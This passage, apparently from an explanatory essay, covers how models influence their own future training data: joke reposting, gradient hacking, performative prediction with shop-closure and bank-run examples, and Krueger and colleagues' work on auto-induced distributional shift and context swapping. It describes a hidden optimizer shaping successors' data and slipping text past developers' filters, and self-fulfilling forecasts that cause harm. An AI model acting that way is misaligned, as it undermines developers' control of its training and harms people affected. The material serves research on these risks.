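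Gao's example involves no hidden aim. A model sometimes writes something funny, people repost it, and the next model learns from the reposts. Suppose that 1 per cent of human texts are jokes, that readers repost jokes twice as often as other text, and that each new model copies its training data perfectly. If a share m of the next dataset consists of reposts of the current model's output, and p is the current share of jokes, the next share is

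(1 − m) × 0.01 + m × 2p/(1 + p)

The result depends heavily on m.

| Share of training data from the model | Jokes in the long run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 90% | 80% |

While the model supplies less than half of the data, human text keeps the share of jokes fairly low. Above half, the model adds more extra jokes in each round than the human text can dilute. Every model in the sequence has zero excess loss on its own training data, so the guarantee for a perfect imitator holds in each round. But more and more of the text being imitated comes from earlier models and has been filtered by readers' tastes.

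Gao doesn't count this as gradient hacking in the strict sense, because each model influences only its successors. He expects the effect to stay small for ordinary language models because complicated schemes would get lost in the chaos of the real world, simple ones such as jokes have limited effects, and people already repost what amuses them. He compares the process to reinforcement learning with one update a year. Updates would come much faster if a developer trained a model directly on its own recent output, which may also leave out the human readers.

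A hidden optimizer could use the same loop deliberately. The flawed-code experiment with GPT-4o showed that a small dataset can change a model broadly, so the optimizer might not need to supply much text to affect the next model. But it would have to identify text that would have the intended effect, get that text past the developers' filters, and keep it from being diluted by the rest of the dataset. It would also need an aim that its successor's behaviour could serve. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) discusses evidence that a model can alter its behaviour to influence its own training, but that training is reinforcement learning, not imitation.

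### Forecasts that change the outcome

A model can also influence later data without writing any of it, because people act on what it predicts. Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about a forecasting system that its makers designed only to be accurate. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* highlights two of the problems in the story, that the system's forecasts can be self-fulfilling and that it may nudge the world to be more predictable.

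Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) described such feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best possible for the world it has helped to create, and performatively optimal if it achieves the lowest loss once its effect on the world is counted.

Suppose a system publishes the probability q that a shop will close this year, and customers and suppliers react so that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5q. If the first forecast is 30 per cent, 45 per cent of such shops close. A system retrained on this outcome forecasts 45 per cent, and then 52.5 per cent of the shops close. The forecasts approach 60 per cent, and the remaining gap halves each time. 60 per cent is the stable point, because that forecast is correct and further retraining doesn't change it. The expected log loss there is 0.67 nats.

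A system that took account of its own influence could lower its log loss to about 0.64 nats by forecasting about 82 per cent. About 71 per cent of the shops would then close, so the forecast would be too high. But it would also make the outcome more predictable, which would reduce the loss by more than the error increased it.

Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to the exaggerated forecast. At each round, gradient descent moves the forecast towards the closure rate in the current data, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed that rate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved losses, repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the world reacts weakly enough to the predictions. The shops still close more often than they would have if the system had published nothing, although training never rewarded the system for closing them.

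If the reaction is stronger, there can be several stable points. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if the published forecast is low and a 99 per cent chance if it is high, because a high forecast starts a run. Forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent are then both correct. The expected log loss is about 0.33 nats for the low forecast and 0.06 for the high one, because the outcome is closer to certain. Retraining stays at whichever forecast it reaches first. An optimizer that aimed at long-term accuracy would choose the high forecast, even though that forecast causes the run.

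### When selection favours influence

A developer can create a preference for influence without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's outputs change its future inputs. Even if the objective that developers wrote contains no incentive to cause such a shift, another part of the training process may introduce one.

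One test by Krueger and colleagues resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a learner's present and future selves. Defecting earns more reward now, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step. The learner's objective includes only the current reward, so the learner should always defect. The researchers added an outer process that trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with altered copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated tended to perform better because they benefited from their own earlier choices. The outer process could therefore lead to cooperation, even though each learner's own objective still ignored the future.

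A similar outer process could operate on the bank forecasts. Suppose a developer releases ten forecasting models in ten cities and keeps the one with the lowest log loss after a year. A model whose high forecasts caused runs on the local banks would have an advantage over otherwise comparable models that caused no runs. The developer would select it for its accuracy, even though gradient descent had never rewarded it for causing runs. The rule for consequence-invariant training therefore also covers the choice of which saved copy to keep. An ordinary language model developer avoids the problem by comparing candidates on text written before any of them was released, but may not avoid it if the comparison is how well they predict their own users' later messages.

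Krueger and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which they call context swapping. The learners regularly exchange environments, so that none of them benefits from changes it made itself. In the forecasting example, each model would move to another city before the developer measured its accuracy. This works only if the environments are separate, and language models that publish their output on the same internet and later learn from it all share one environment.
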